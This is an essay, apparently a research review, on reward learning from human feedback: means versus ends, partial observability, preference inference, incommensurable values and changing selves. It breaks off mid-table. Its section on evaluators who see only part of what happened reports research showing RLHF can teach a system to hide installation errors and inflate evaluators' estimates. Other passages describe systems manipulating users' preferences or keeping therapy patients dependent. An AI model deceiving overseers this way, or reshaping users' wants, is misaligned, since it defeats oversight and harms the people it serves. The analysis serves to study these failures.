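Most reward learning assumes partial return. But in the experiment with two games, people's answers fitted regret better than partial return, even after training in partial return. Apparently they judged a path partly by where it was likely to lead. A method that assumes partial return will therefore fail to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

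*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* illustrates the confusion between means and ends with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, in which case her assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike the taste and be thinking of her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

The paper derives the confusion from how people compare short clips of behaviour. Suppose two clips start in the same state and last a single step. A person who thinks ahead prefers the clip that ends in the state with the higher *value*, meaning the rewards they expect from there on. The learning method assumes that they prefer the clip that ends in the state with the higher immediate reward. If the comparisons connect all the states, the method therefore learns the value of each state and labels it as reward. The paper proves this for unlimited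 data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value.

This confusion can leave an agent stuck at an intermediate goal forever. The paper's example has three states:

1. In the ordinary state the reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε.
2. In the intermediate state the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
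3. In the final state the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the ordinary state.

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends about 100 steps in the ordinary state on each round. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.01 × (100 − 1)/1.02, or about 0.97 per step. Now consider a learned reward that is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people regard reaching it as progress. Under this learned reward, moving on averages about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state averages 5, so the agent stays. Its true average is then −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, the agent stays whenever the learned reward for the intermediate state is above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the final state.

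Such a small error does so much harm in this environment because the agent can't return often to the state that people really want, and it can easily stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. The theorem about severe misalignment covers only this three-state example, but similar behaviour has occurred in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned its rewards from people stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, since completing the level would have ended the game.

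The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts with resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the system learns to value the short periods for their own sake, it may keep a patient practising them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

Bob the believer may present the same difficulty. If he watches conspiracy videos only to learn the truth, a method that records his 100 as a reward for watching misrepresents what he wants. Developers need to know what he believes to correct this.

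### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can be calm, attentive and consistent and still be wrong about what an AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in cases where part of the system's work is hidden from the evaluator. In one example, a system installs software and can suppress error messages in the log, which is all the evaluator sees. If the evaluator tends to assume that no message means no failure, ordinary RLHF will teach the system to hide its failures.

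In general, RLHF of this kind maximises how good the system's behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no truly optimal policy looks best, the system must increase people's overestimates of its performance, give up real performance to correct their underestimates, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Developers can do better if they know what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues represent these beliefs as probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log reports a successful installation, and that the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the system did or did not switch off error messages. From the evaluator's comparisons, the developers work out that this log is worth 10. They then know only that

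0.5 × (value of success with messages on) + 0.5 × (value of success with messages off) = 10

Both values could be 10, but they could also be 0 and 20, in which case the system should switch the messages off. More comparisons involving this log can't show which pair is right. If another log led the evaluator to think the messages were 90% likely to be on, and the developers worked out that that log was also worth 10, they would have a second equation. The only solution to both equations is that both values are 10.

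Lang and colleagues prove in general that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, developers can't distinguish between sets of rewards whose expected totals under those beliefs differ only by a constant. In the example about suppressed errors, the remaining ambiguity includes rewards that would make hiding errors the best policy. In another example, about software that can produce overly long logs, the ambiguity disappears because the only alternatives that fit the answers violate the assumption that the total is a sum of rewards for individual states.

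In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that test. They also prove that, when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the developers' model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals.

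But nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Developers who knew about the mistake could attribute the reward to grasping, which the evaluators thought they were rewarding.

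Lang and Forré assume that a person's overall evaluation is a weighted sum of features. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Because developers will rarely know anyone's exact beliefs, they also define a looser model that only needs to be able to represent everything the exact one could. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

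This is probably the best available answer to the objection that people's states of mind are messy, at least when the mess consists of false beliefs. If developers know that Bob the believer thinks the stories are true, they can attribute his 100 to learning the truth. But Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator with one fixed reward function and no changing internal state. A perfect model of beliefs also wouldn't help with Diana, whose two selves disagree though neither is misinformed.

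### Asking more often

Developers might hope to avoid most of these difficulties by asking each question many times and averaging the answers. To see when this works, we can write a person's answer on one occasion as

answer = value + bias + random error

If the random errors are independent and typically about 20 points in size, the average of 100 answers will be off by about 20/√100 = 2 points. So averaging works well if Bob sometimes presses the wrong button or can't decide between two close options. Boerstler and colleagues accept that ordinary surveys may be adequate where people have clear preferences or where 80 to 90% stability is good enough.

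Averaging doesn't reduce the bias because it is the same in every answer. An evaluator who never sees the suppressed error messages will be as misinformed for the hundredth rating as for the first. Averaging over many people doesn't remove a bias they share either, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue from their finding about harm ratings.

Asking people at different times might make a constant bias vary, but the result then depends on when they are asked. Suppose the developers ask Diana about nudges on ten occasions, and she answers −100 when tired and 100 when energised. If she is tired on seven of them, the average is −40 and the trainer leaves her alone. If she is tired on three, the average is 40 and the trainer nudges her. Neither timetable is neutral, so the developers' choice of when to ask would decide whether her tired or energised answers prevail.

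A real change in someone's values causes a similar problem. If Bob answers −100 for a month, becomes a believer and then answers 100 for a month, his answers average 0, as if he didn't care either way, though he cared strongly in both months. Giving more weight to recent answers would move the average toward his new view, but that is right only if his change of mind should count.

If questioning people creates or changes their preferences, asking again may make things worse. In the second kidney study, the participants who simplified their decisions had faced 60 comparisons in every session, and the repetition may have taught them to concentrate on a few features. To test this, researchers would need to compare them with people who went the same two weeks without the questions, but neither kidney study had such a group.

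Repeating questions is more useful for finding unstable answers than for fixing them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items to check how far developers can trust the rest, which would take little extra work. Developers who find an unstable answer must still decide whether to average it, discard it or treat it as a change of mind. To discard it as an error, they need some idea of what the person really wants, and many people would look for that in a true reward function underlying the person's changing states.

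## Is there a true reward function, and could anyone obtain it?

Alice gives different answers when she is hungry, full, worried or reassured. If developers had a single true reward function that represented what she wants all things considered, free of error and bias, they would not need to choose between her earlier and later evaluations. Carroll and colleagues do not rely on this idea because they doubt that such a function exists and expect that nobody could obtain it if it did.

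The claim that Alice has no overall ranking of outcomes and the claim that she has one, but no method can recover it from what she says and does, need separate arguments.

### Does a true reward function exist?

A true reward function would require a correct choice of the objective U(ξ), and Carroll and colleagues think there may not be one. They cite philosophers who share this doubt, and as further support they point to their own comparison of eight objectives, all of which were flawed. This comparison is weak evidence, because eight simple formulas could all fail even if a more complicated one is right.

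A reward function is easy to write if the designers already know the right behaviour. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, they can reward an agent with +1 whenever it acts that way and −1 whenever it doesn't. Rewards built from U(ξ) also require the designers to know the right behaviour in advance. But they want a true reward function to give them a ranking of outcomes from which they can work out the right behaviour in situations nobody has considered.

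As mentioned earlier, a reward function without memory can capture a person's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms for preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in a circle.
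- **Independence:** if Alice prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

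John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the first four axioms give every history h a utility u(h). The reward for an event can then be the amount by which it raises or lowers the utility of the history so far. The fifth axiom removes the need to remember that history, because it implies that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This is a strong condition in Bob's case. Suppose t is an evening on which the system deceives him, and h is the contented year that follows. A designer may want to disregard the contentment that comes from the deception but still count Bob's pleasure in a friend's wedding. The formula doesn't allow this, because γ(t) scales everything that follows by the same amount. The designer can avoid this problem by recording the deception in the state, so the fifth axiom is mainly a technical obstacle, while completeness is harder to deal with.

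### Values that cannot be ranked

Completeness allows Alice to be indifferent between two options, but it doesn't allow her to have no preference at all. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the difference with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his elderly mother. He finds neither option better. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would break the tie. But he would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, so the options are not equal either. Wang calls them incommensurable.

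No reward function can represent this. If fighting and staying at home are both worth 50, then fighting with the small improvement is worth more, say 51, and beats staying at home. If staying at home is worth more than 51, it beats both versions of fighting. Whatever numbers we choose, at least one of the two comparisons has a winner that the student doesn't recognise.

The usual way of collecting preferences conceals such cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people choose between two options and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. Suppose the student, when forced to choose, picks fighting over home half the time, and picks the improved version of fighting over the original 95% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, fighting and home have equal rewards,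 and the improvement adds about 2.9 to the reward for fighting. The model then predicts that he will pick the improved version over home 95% of the time. If he still picks it only half the time, the developers will conclude that he chooses badly. The paper warns that forced comparisons can make a fully rational person appear to have limited rationality.

Sartre's student is an extreme example, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, anyone who tries to write a complete utility function must either weight the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting rankings depending on the context, or leave some values out.

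A person can even rank every pair of options and still not have a scalar reward function, one that gives each outcome a single ordinary number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Suppose that for Bob, avoiding deception trumps having company, and that he would not accept even a tiny risk of deception for any amount of company. He ranks three lives in this order:

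honest with company > honest without company > deceived with company

If the first two are worth 11 and 10 to him and the third is worth minus a million, a one in ten million chance of the third lowers the value of the first only to about 10.9. That is still more than 10, so by these numbers Bob should take the risk in order to have company. Any finite penalty gives the same result when the probability is small enough. Bob's preferences satisfy completeness but violate continuity.

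### The case for a single number

Defenders of scalar reward have good replies to some of these objections, including the common one that people are too irrational to have reward functions. Bowling and colleagues argue that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. A weak chess player may consistently want to win, so erratic behaviour doesn't show that there is no true reward function behind it.

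Another reply is that preferences which break the axioms can look odd on inspection. Suppose a taxi company wants its cars to be as fast as possible, provided that their average safety score is at least 0. It compares three ways of driving:

| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 | 0 |
| Reckless | 10 | −1 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers moderate to reckless driving because reckless driving breaks the safety rule. But if a coin toss decides between each of these and very cautious driving, both mixtures satisfy the rule. The company then prefers the reckless mixture, because its average speed is 5 and the moderate mixture's is 1. Bowling and colleagues show that rules like this can violate independence, which means no scalar reward expresses them. A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the company's rule is at fault, since it makes reckless driving acceptable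 whenever the coin might also land on the cautious option.

Completeness also has a philosophical defence. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that if two things can be judged by how good they are, one of them must be at least as good as the other. They think this follows from the logic of words like "better", as does the rule that if soup is better than salad and salad is better than dessert, soup is better than dessert. Some of their arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. On this principle, if it would be good for the student to fight but not good for him to stay at home, then fighting is better, so the two options are comparable. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the arguments based on this principle.

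*The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the student's reaction doesn't show whether the options are truly incomparable or "better than" is vague. Perhaps it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Even if all options are comparable, developers may have nothing to elicit. If Dorr and colleagues are right, either fighting or staying at home is at least as good as the other, but it doesn't follow that the student prefers either, or that anyone could find out which is better. Wang thinks people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference they did not have before. If so, the student creates his eventual ranking, and no method could have found it beforehand.

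Some researchers would therefore give up on a single number and look for Pareto-efficient options. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement. But Wang points out that a Pareto method can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. If preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake count as separate objectives, doing either is Pareto efficient, because choosing one means giving up the other. The system still needs some other way to identify this choice as easy.

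Most people therefore probably don't have a true reward function that ranks every possible outcome. But gaps in the ranking may not matter for a given decision. If two options are incomparable and both are acceptable, a system can use a reward function that favours either one without doing wrong, though that function will be one of several acceptable ones rather than the true one.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give a different reason to doubt that a true reward function exists. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but its supervisor has mixed up which is which. Any reward that the supervisor expects to produce the safe outcome will produce the unsafe one, and vice versa. They conclude that we can't speak of a single true reward function that holds in both the supervisor's and the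 robot's understanding of the task.

This result depends on how they define rewards. In their model, a reward depends on a state and an action, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward it only for pressing a switch. In a DR-MDP, the reward R_θ(s, a, s′) can also depend on where the action leads. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be correct in both pictures. The example is better evidence that mistaken beliefs can distort the rewards people specify than that people have no true reward function.

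### Correcting biased feedback

If Alice does have a true reward function, Carroll and colleagues think there are two ways to obtain it. Developers could infer what she really wants from her inconsistent and biased feedback, or they could put her in conditions where her feedback has no bias.

Working back from her choices to what she wants requires knowing how the two differ. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) examined whether a method could learn this from a person's behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between a person's reward function and behaviour a *planner*. A planner p, which includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function R into a policy π. An observer who knows π has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

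Suppose Alice orders salad when she is rested and a burger when she is tired. Let R give 1 to whichever meal she would order in each state and 0 to the other. At least four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, but they give her assistant different advice:

| Explanation | Best order when she is rested | Best order when she is tired |
|---|---|---|
| Her reward function is R and she picks the meal with the highest reward | Salad | Burger |
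| Her reward function is −R and she picks the meal with the lowest reward | Burger | Salad |
| She follows a fixed rule and every meal has reward 0 | Either | Either |
| She always wants salad but gives in to temptation when tired | Salad | Salad |

The second explanation works because its two reversals cancel out. Under −R, the salad is worth −1 to rested Alice and the burger 0, so someone who always picks the option with the lowest reward picks the salad. In general, if (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that acts on any reward function as p would act on its negative.

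Without any assumption about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, every reward function fits every behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. This ambiguity is worse than the one Amin and Singh's experimenter could remove by rearranging mazes, since that experimenter knew the agent was behaving optimally.

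The potential loss is large. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the assistant must choose one meal for Alice, the wrong choice could earn as much as 2 less than the right one. The assistant could limit its worst expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general result by Everitt and colleagues, which is that for any policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

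### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference can't rule out the idea that Alice wants the opposite of everything she chooses, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour is 1,000 bits long (all the lengths here are invented). No explanation can be much shorter than that, because anyone who has a planner and a reward function can reproduce her behaviour by running one on the other. The other lengths might be:

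| Explanation | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| She follows a fixed rule and every meal has reward 0 | 1,005 |
| She maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever she would do | 1,010 |
| She minimises the negative of that reward | 1,015 |
| She wants salad but gives in when tired | 1,500 |
| She wants the opposite, and her planner is reversed too | 1,505 |

The first three explanations need only the program for her behaviour and a few extra instructions. The sensible explanation must also describe what tempts her and how strongly tiredness affects her, so a strict preference for short programs would select one of the first three. It would also favour the sensible explanation only slightly over its reversal, which is just a couple of minus signs longer.

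Two parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. They also conjecture but do not prove that sensible explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of each such effect. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a reward function from its negative.

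### Adding a normative assumption

Nobody would seriously believe that Alice wants the opposite of what she picks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and where they make mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

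Armstrong replies to the theorem that such an assumption can be short even if the reward function it selects is very long. For example, an artificial agent's code might have one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to pick actions. A short program could search the code for two components with this relationship and report the first as the agent's reward function. The program would be just as short if the scoring component ran to a million lines, in the same way that the instruction "read the book on the table" is short however long the book is.

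This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes learning human values hopeless. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, and an assumption that fits in one sentence may be enough. But the reply doesn't provide a sentence that works for people. The short program would find no such components in a human brain. No program can reliably check arbitrary code for them either, and the search also depends on components doing what they appear to do.

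Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate that last difficulty with poker. A player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She may instead want to charm him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he must have an even better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If she were a program, we could look for a variable named "probability of winning" and see how she uses it, but we would have to trust that the name was accurate. In a brain, researchers would have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for.

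### When developers know something about the errors

Developers usually know more than the theorem assumes. They may know what kind of mistake people make but not whether a particular person makes it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. An AI system sees the choices but not the results, and tries to tell whether the person is biased.

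One kind of bias does not depend on what the person believes. The person perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, so the success rate they perceive is

v + (u − v) × true success rate

Suppose Alice tries two restaurants and would enjoy 75% of her meals at the first and 25% at the second. If u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, she perceives rates of 65% and 35%. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices will then follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose true rates are 65% and 35%, so an observer could never tell the two apart. This does little harm, because the first restaurant is better for both people. But if u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, Alice perceives 35% and 65%. She will come to favour the second restaurant, and an observer can't tell her from someone who really is better off there.

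Confirmation bias is easier to detect, because it depends on what the person already believes. Someone confident that an option is good tends to discount its failures. The system can test for this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that after enough failures, the system can detect the bias from a single further choice with an arbitrarily small chance of error, if the person was confident enough at the start.

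So knowing the form of an error can make it detectable. But the test requires the system to arrange a series of bad meals for Alice, which itself influences her. It also distinguishes only between two candidate descriptions that the researchers supplied, so it could misclassify her if she had a third bias.

Developers could instead try to make their models of behaviour more accurate. Skalse thinks they will never realistically remove all the error, and if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward function, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Skalse derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. But to use those conditions, developers need some idea of how far people depart from the model, and in what direction.

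### Placing the person in ideal conditions

The other way to obtain a true reward function is to ask someone who has no biases to correct. The philosopher Roderick Firth described such a person in 1952, when he proposed that moral claims are claims about how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows all the relevant facts and can imagine them all vividly at once. The observer has no personal stake and no passions that would distort judgement, but is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt's later version, which Carroll and colleagues quote, is "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial and calm.

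Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. He proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had matured further in one another's company. "Extrapolated" refers to working out what people would want, and "coherent" to the condition that the system should act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

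These proposals have different aims. An impartial observer judges what is right, which may not be what Bob wants even on reflection. The observer might prefer, for example, that Bob give his evenings to charity. Developers would need an idealised version of Bob himself to get a reward function that is true of him.

The idea works fairly well in his case, since his two selves may disagree only about whether the stories are true, but it works less well for Diana. Carroll and colleagues compare treating energised Diana as her "higher self" to Firth's and Yudkowsky's reasoning, but being energised is not one of the ideal conditions. Tired Diana may be calm and know all the facts about exercise. To decide how much energy her ideal self has, developers would have to decide which of her evaluations to trust, which is what they wanted the ideal self to tell them.

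In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised deeper objections to accounts that define a person's good by what they would want with full information. Sobel questioned whether one mind could hold all the information. To compare the lives she could lead, Alice would need to know what each is like from the inside, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers living in a big city can't also know what it is like to have known only a small religious community. If Alice tried the lives one after another, each would colour her experience of the next. If she forgot each life before starting the next and regained all her memories at the end, her reaction might reflect the shock of remembering more than the merits of the lives.

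Rosati also questioned why people should accept such a self's verdict. Absorbing that much information could change Alice's character enough that her informed self would care about quite different things. Alice could reasonably ask why this near-stranger's wishes should decide how she lives.

Peter Railton offered a partial reply. He suggested asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. Informed Alice might have lost all interest in cooking after experiencing every possible meal, but she could still recognise that cooking is good for Alice as she is. Railton's proposal prevents the informed self's own tastes from deciding the matter, but it doesn't explain how informed Alice can hold all those perspectives together, or why her advice has authority if her values have changed as well.

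A more modest reply is that most decisions don't require full information. Bob needs to know that certain stories are false, not what every possible life is like. If we correct only that mistake, he remains recognisably himself, so neither Sobel's nor Rosati's objection has much force. But somebody must choose which mistakes to correct, and a believer will dispute the choice.

Carroll and colleagues object more simply that nobody can reach these ideal states, so no developer could collect feedback from someone in one. Firth's and Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that developers need only predict what the idealised person would say. But that prediction needs a model that separates Bob's mistakes from his values, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The result may also depend on the order of the changes. If a system corrects the believer's factual errors first, he may stop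 wishing to be a fearless opponent of official lies, but if it first makes him more like the person he wishes he were, he may reject the corrections.

### When is an approximation good enough?

Carroll and colleagues call it a "non-starter" to assume access to the correct reward functions when trying to *ensure* that learned rewards lead to the right behaviour for both Bob and Diana. They are right about such a guarantee, because we have no theory of human error and cannot interview a person's ideal self. They also doubt that better approximations will eventually make the remaining errors unimportant, because they know of no convincing proposal that would scale.

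But many decisions don't need a guarantee, and the effect of the remaining uncertainty can be measured. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take all the reward functions that fit the available feedback and measure how much performance an application could lose because the feedback can't identify the right one. They propose choosing the option that does best in the worst case across that set.

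Alice's meals show when this helps. Suppose the developers of her assistant assume that she wants something and that it is not the opposite of what she chooses. Two explanations remain from the earlier table: she likes burgers when tired, or she always wants salad and sometimes gives in. She wants salad when rested under both explanations, so the assistant can order it without knowing which is true. When she is tired, the right order depends on which explanation is true, and a mistake in either direction may be equally bad. Without the normative assumption, the set would also contain the reversed reward function, and the assistant could not be sure what to order even when she is rested.

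An approximation can be enough for Bob and Diana too. Suppose the developers think that one of the two reward functions in each case is the true one, but are not certain which. Let q be their confidence in the uninfluenced self. Over three steps, the expected totals are:

- leaving the person alone: 30q − 300(1 − q)
- influencing the person: −300q + 300(1 − q)

Leaving the person alone is better when q is above about 65%. Developers who are 80% confident in Bob as he is now will leave him alone. If they are 80% confident in energised Diana, then q is 20% in her case and they will nudge her. They reach both of the answers that Carroll and colleagues assumed to be right, without being close to certain. But the rewards for Bob and Diana are identical, so the rewards can't explain why the developers' confidence differs. The developers must have relied on something else, such as the view that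 deception discredits a preference and exercise does not.

This method becomes less safe when a system can influence what people come to want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent may act on a very unlikely reward function if the rewards under that function are large enough. Suppose the developers are 99% confident in Bob's current reward function, but the system could turn him into a fanatic who assigns 20,000 to each step with conspiracy theories and −100 to each step without them. The expected total is 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 300 = 26.7 for leaving him alone and −0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 60,000 = 303 for influencing him, so the system would turn him into the fanatic. An approximate reward function is therefore safest where the plausible candidates agree and the system has little power over the person's preferences, and least safe for the decisions that create normative ambiguity.

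Carroll and colleagues also mention a less ambitious possibility, that a person has a different true reward function for each state of mind rather than a single one overall. Developers might then hope to learn each of these correctly without first deciding which version of Bob or Diana is the true one.

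## Would correct rewards for every state of mind be enough?

Suppose developers learned the true reward function for each state of mind. They would know exactly what Bob wants now and what he would want as a believer, and what Diana wants when tired and when energised. Carroll and colleagues suspect that Bob's and Diana's cases could still look identical, because reward values from different people, or from one person at different times, may not be *comparable*, that is, on the same scale.

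Even if developers know a self's preferences perfectly, those preferences do not determine the unit or zero point of its rewards. With only two actions and a fixed number of steps, we can therefore write any self that prefers to be left alone as (10, −100) and any self that prefers influence as (−100, 100). Unless we can compare rewards between selves, the table for Bob and Diana also fits a child who resists piano lessons and later loves them, and a lonely man whom a cult recruits.

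The claim also depends on what "true" means. If it means "corrected for false beliefs", the two Bobs may agree, as they did when the designers asked about stories labelled false. The claim therefore needs a believer whose values have changed too, such as one who would still want the excitement and the new friends after learning that the stories were false. Such people surely exist, so this narrows the claim without refuting it.

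### Multiplying one self's numbers by ten

Multiply by ten every number that Bob gives as he is now. He gives 100 to being left alone and −1,000 to seeing conspiracy theories. Like halving Alice's numbers, this leaves his preferences unchanged. Over three steps, the totals become:

| Objective | Original: leave alone | Original: show conspiracies | Multiplied: leave alone | Multiplied: show conspiracies |
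|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 | 300 | −3,000 |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 | 300 | −800 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Real-time reward now favors leaving Bob alone instead of influencing him. Bob gives the first step of influence −1,000, and the believer's two rewards of 100 no longer make up for it. Doubling Bob's numbers would have been enough, since the totals would then be 60 for leaving him alone and 0 for influencing him. With a factor of ten, influencing him never gives the higher total, however many steps there are, because over H steps leaving him alone totals 100H and influencing him totals 100H − 1,100.

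Under final reward, being left alone and being influenced tie, and any larger factor would reverse their ranking. This happens because final reward compares the number one self gives to being left alone with the number a different self gives to being influenced. Initial reward is unaffected because it uses only one self's numbers.

Common units are not enough for real-time reward either. If we add 100 to each of Bob's original numbers instead of multiplying them, leaving him alone totals 330 and influencing him totals 200, so the choice reverses again.

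A common scale could help if one existed. Suppose that on this scale Bob's present numbers really are 100 and −1,000, while tired Diana's are 1 and −10 because she minds the nudge only a little. Maximizing real-time reward would then mean leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana, since her total is 3 if she is left alone and 190 if she is nudged. But the right answers would again come by luck, because some people mind conspiracy theories only a little, and if Diana hated interruptions enough, she could have exactly Bob's numbers even on this scale.

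### Treating the two selves as voters

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has the same difficulty with comparisons between people. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person always gets their way. Sen later proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people. Initial reward avoids these comparisons by always letting the earliest self get its way, which Arrow's condition rules out.

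Methods that do compare people need different kinds of comparability. Adding up utilities requires common units, while helping whoever is worst off requires knowing whose level is lower. Suppose a system treats Bob's two selves as two voters and can show him conspiracy theories up to three times:

| Times shown | Bob as he is now | Bob the believer | Sum | Lower of the two | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
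| 0 | 30 | −300 | −270 | −300 | 0 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | −180 | −100 | 44,000 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 | −90 | −190 | 44,000 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | 0 | −300 | 0 |

A system that maximises the sum of the rewards shows Bob the material three times, and one that protects the worse-off self shows it once. If we multiply Bob's present rewards by ten, neither system shows him the material.

The last column uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores together. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests applying it across time. In the paper's example, an AI assistant books dinners for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, Klassen et al. count how often each friend has eaten at a favourite kind of place. They then multiply all the counts together, as if each friend at each of these times were a separate individual.

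Multiplying the selves' scores removes the problem of units, because making one self's scores ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the method still needs a zero point. The column above shows each self's gain over its own worst outcome, which favours showing Bob the material once or twice. If we measured gains relative to being left alone, Bob as he is now would lose from any influence, and no option would benefit both selves. The restaurant example avoids this choice because a count of dinners has a natural zero. The friends' tastes also stay fixed in that example, although Klassen and colleagues warn that a system might try to make people's preferences more alike so that they are easier to satisfy.

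In an ordinary vote the electorate already exists, but in Bob's case the system's action determines which Bob exists to vote. Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for collective decisions over time, under which the best policy might begin with something everybody dislikes if this would bring their later preferences into agreement. They also briefly applied standard social choice rules to a person's different selves and found no clear improvement over their own eight objectives. Any rule the designers choose will produce the same result for Diana as for Bob when their numbers are the same.

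### When each self can adjust its numbers

Developers can't fix the scale by lowering Bob's present number until real-time reward leaves him alone, because of Carroll and colleagues' objection that the believer could raise his in reply. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone totals 30, and influencing him totals Bob's present number for seeing the material plus twice the believer's. If each self changes its number just enough to win, the endless escalation begins like this:

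| Who adjusts | Bob's present number | Believer's number | Total for influence | Result |
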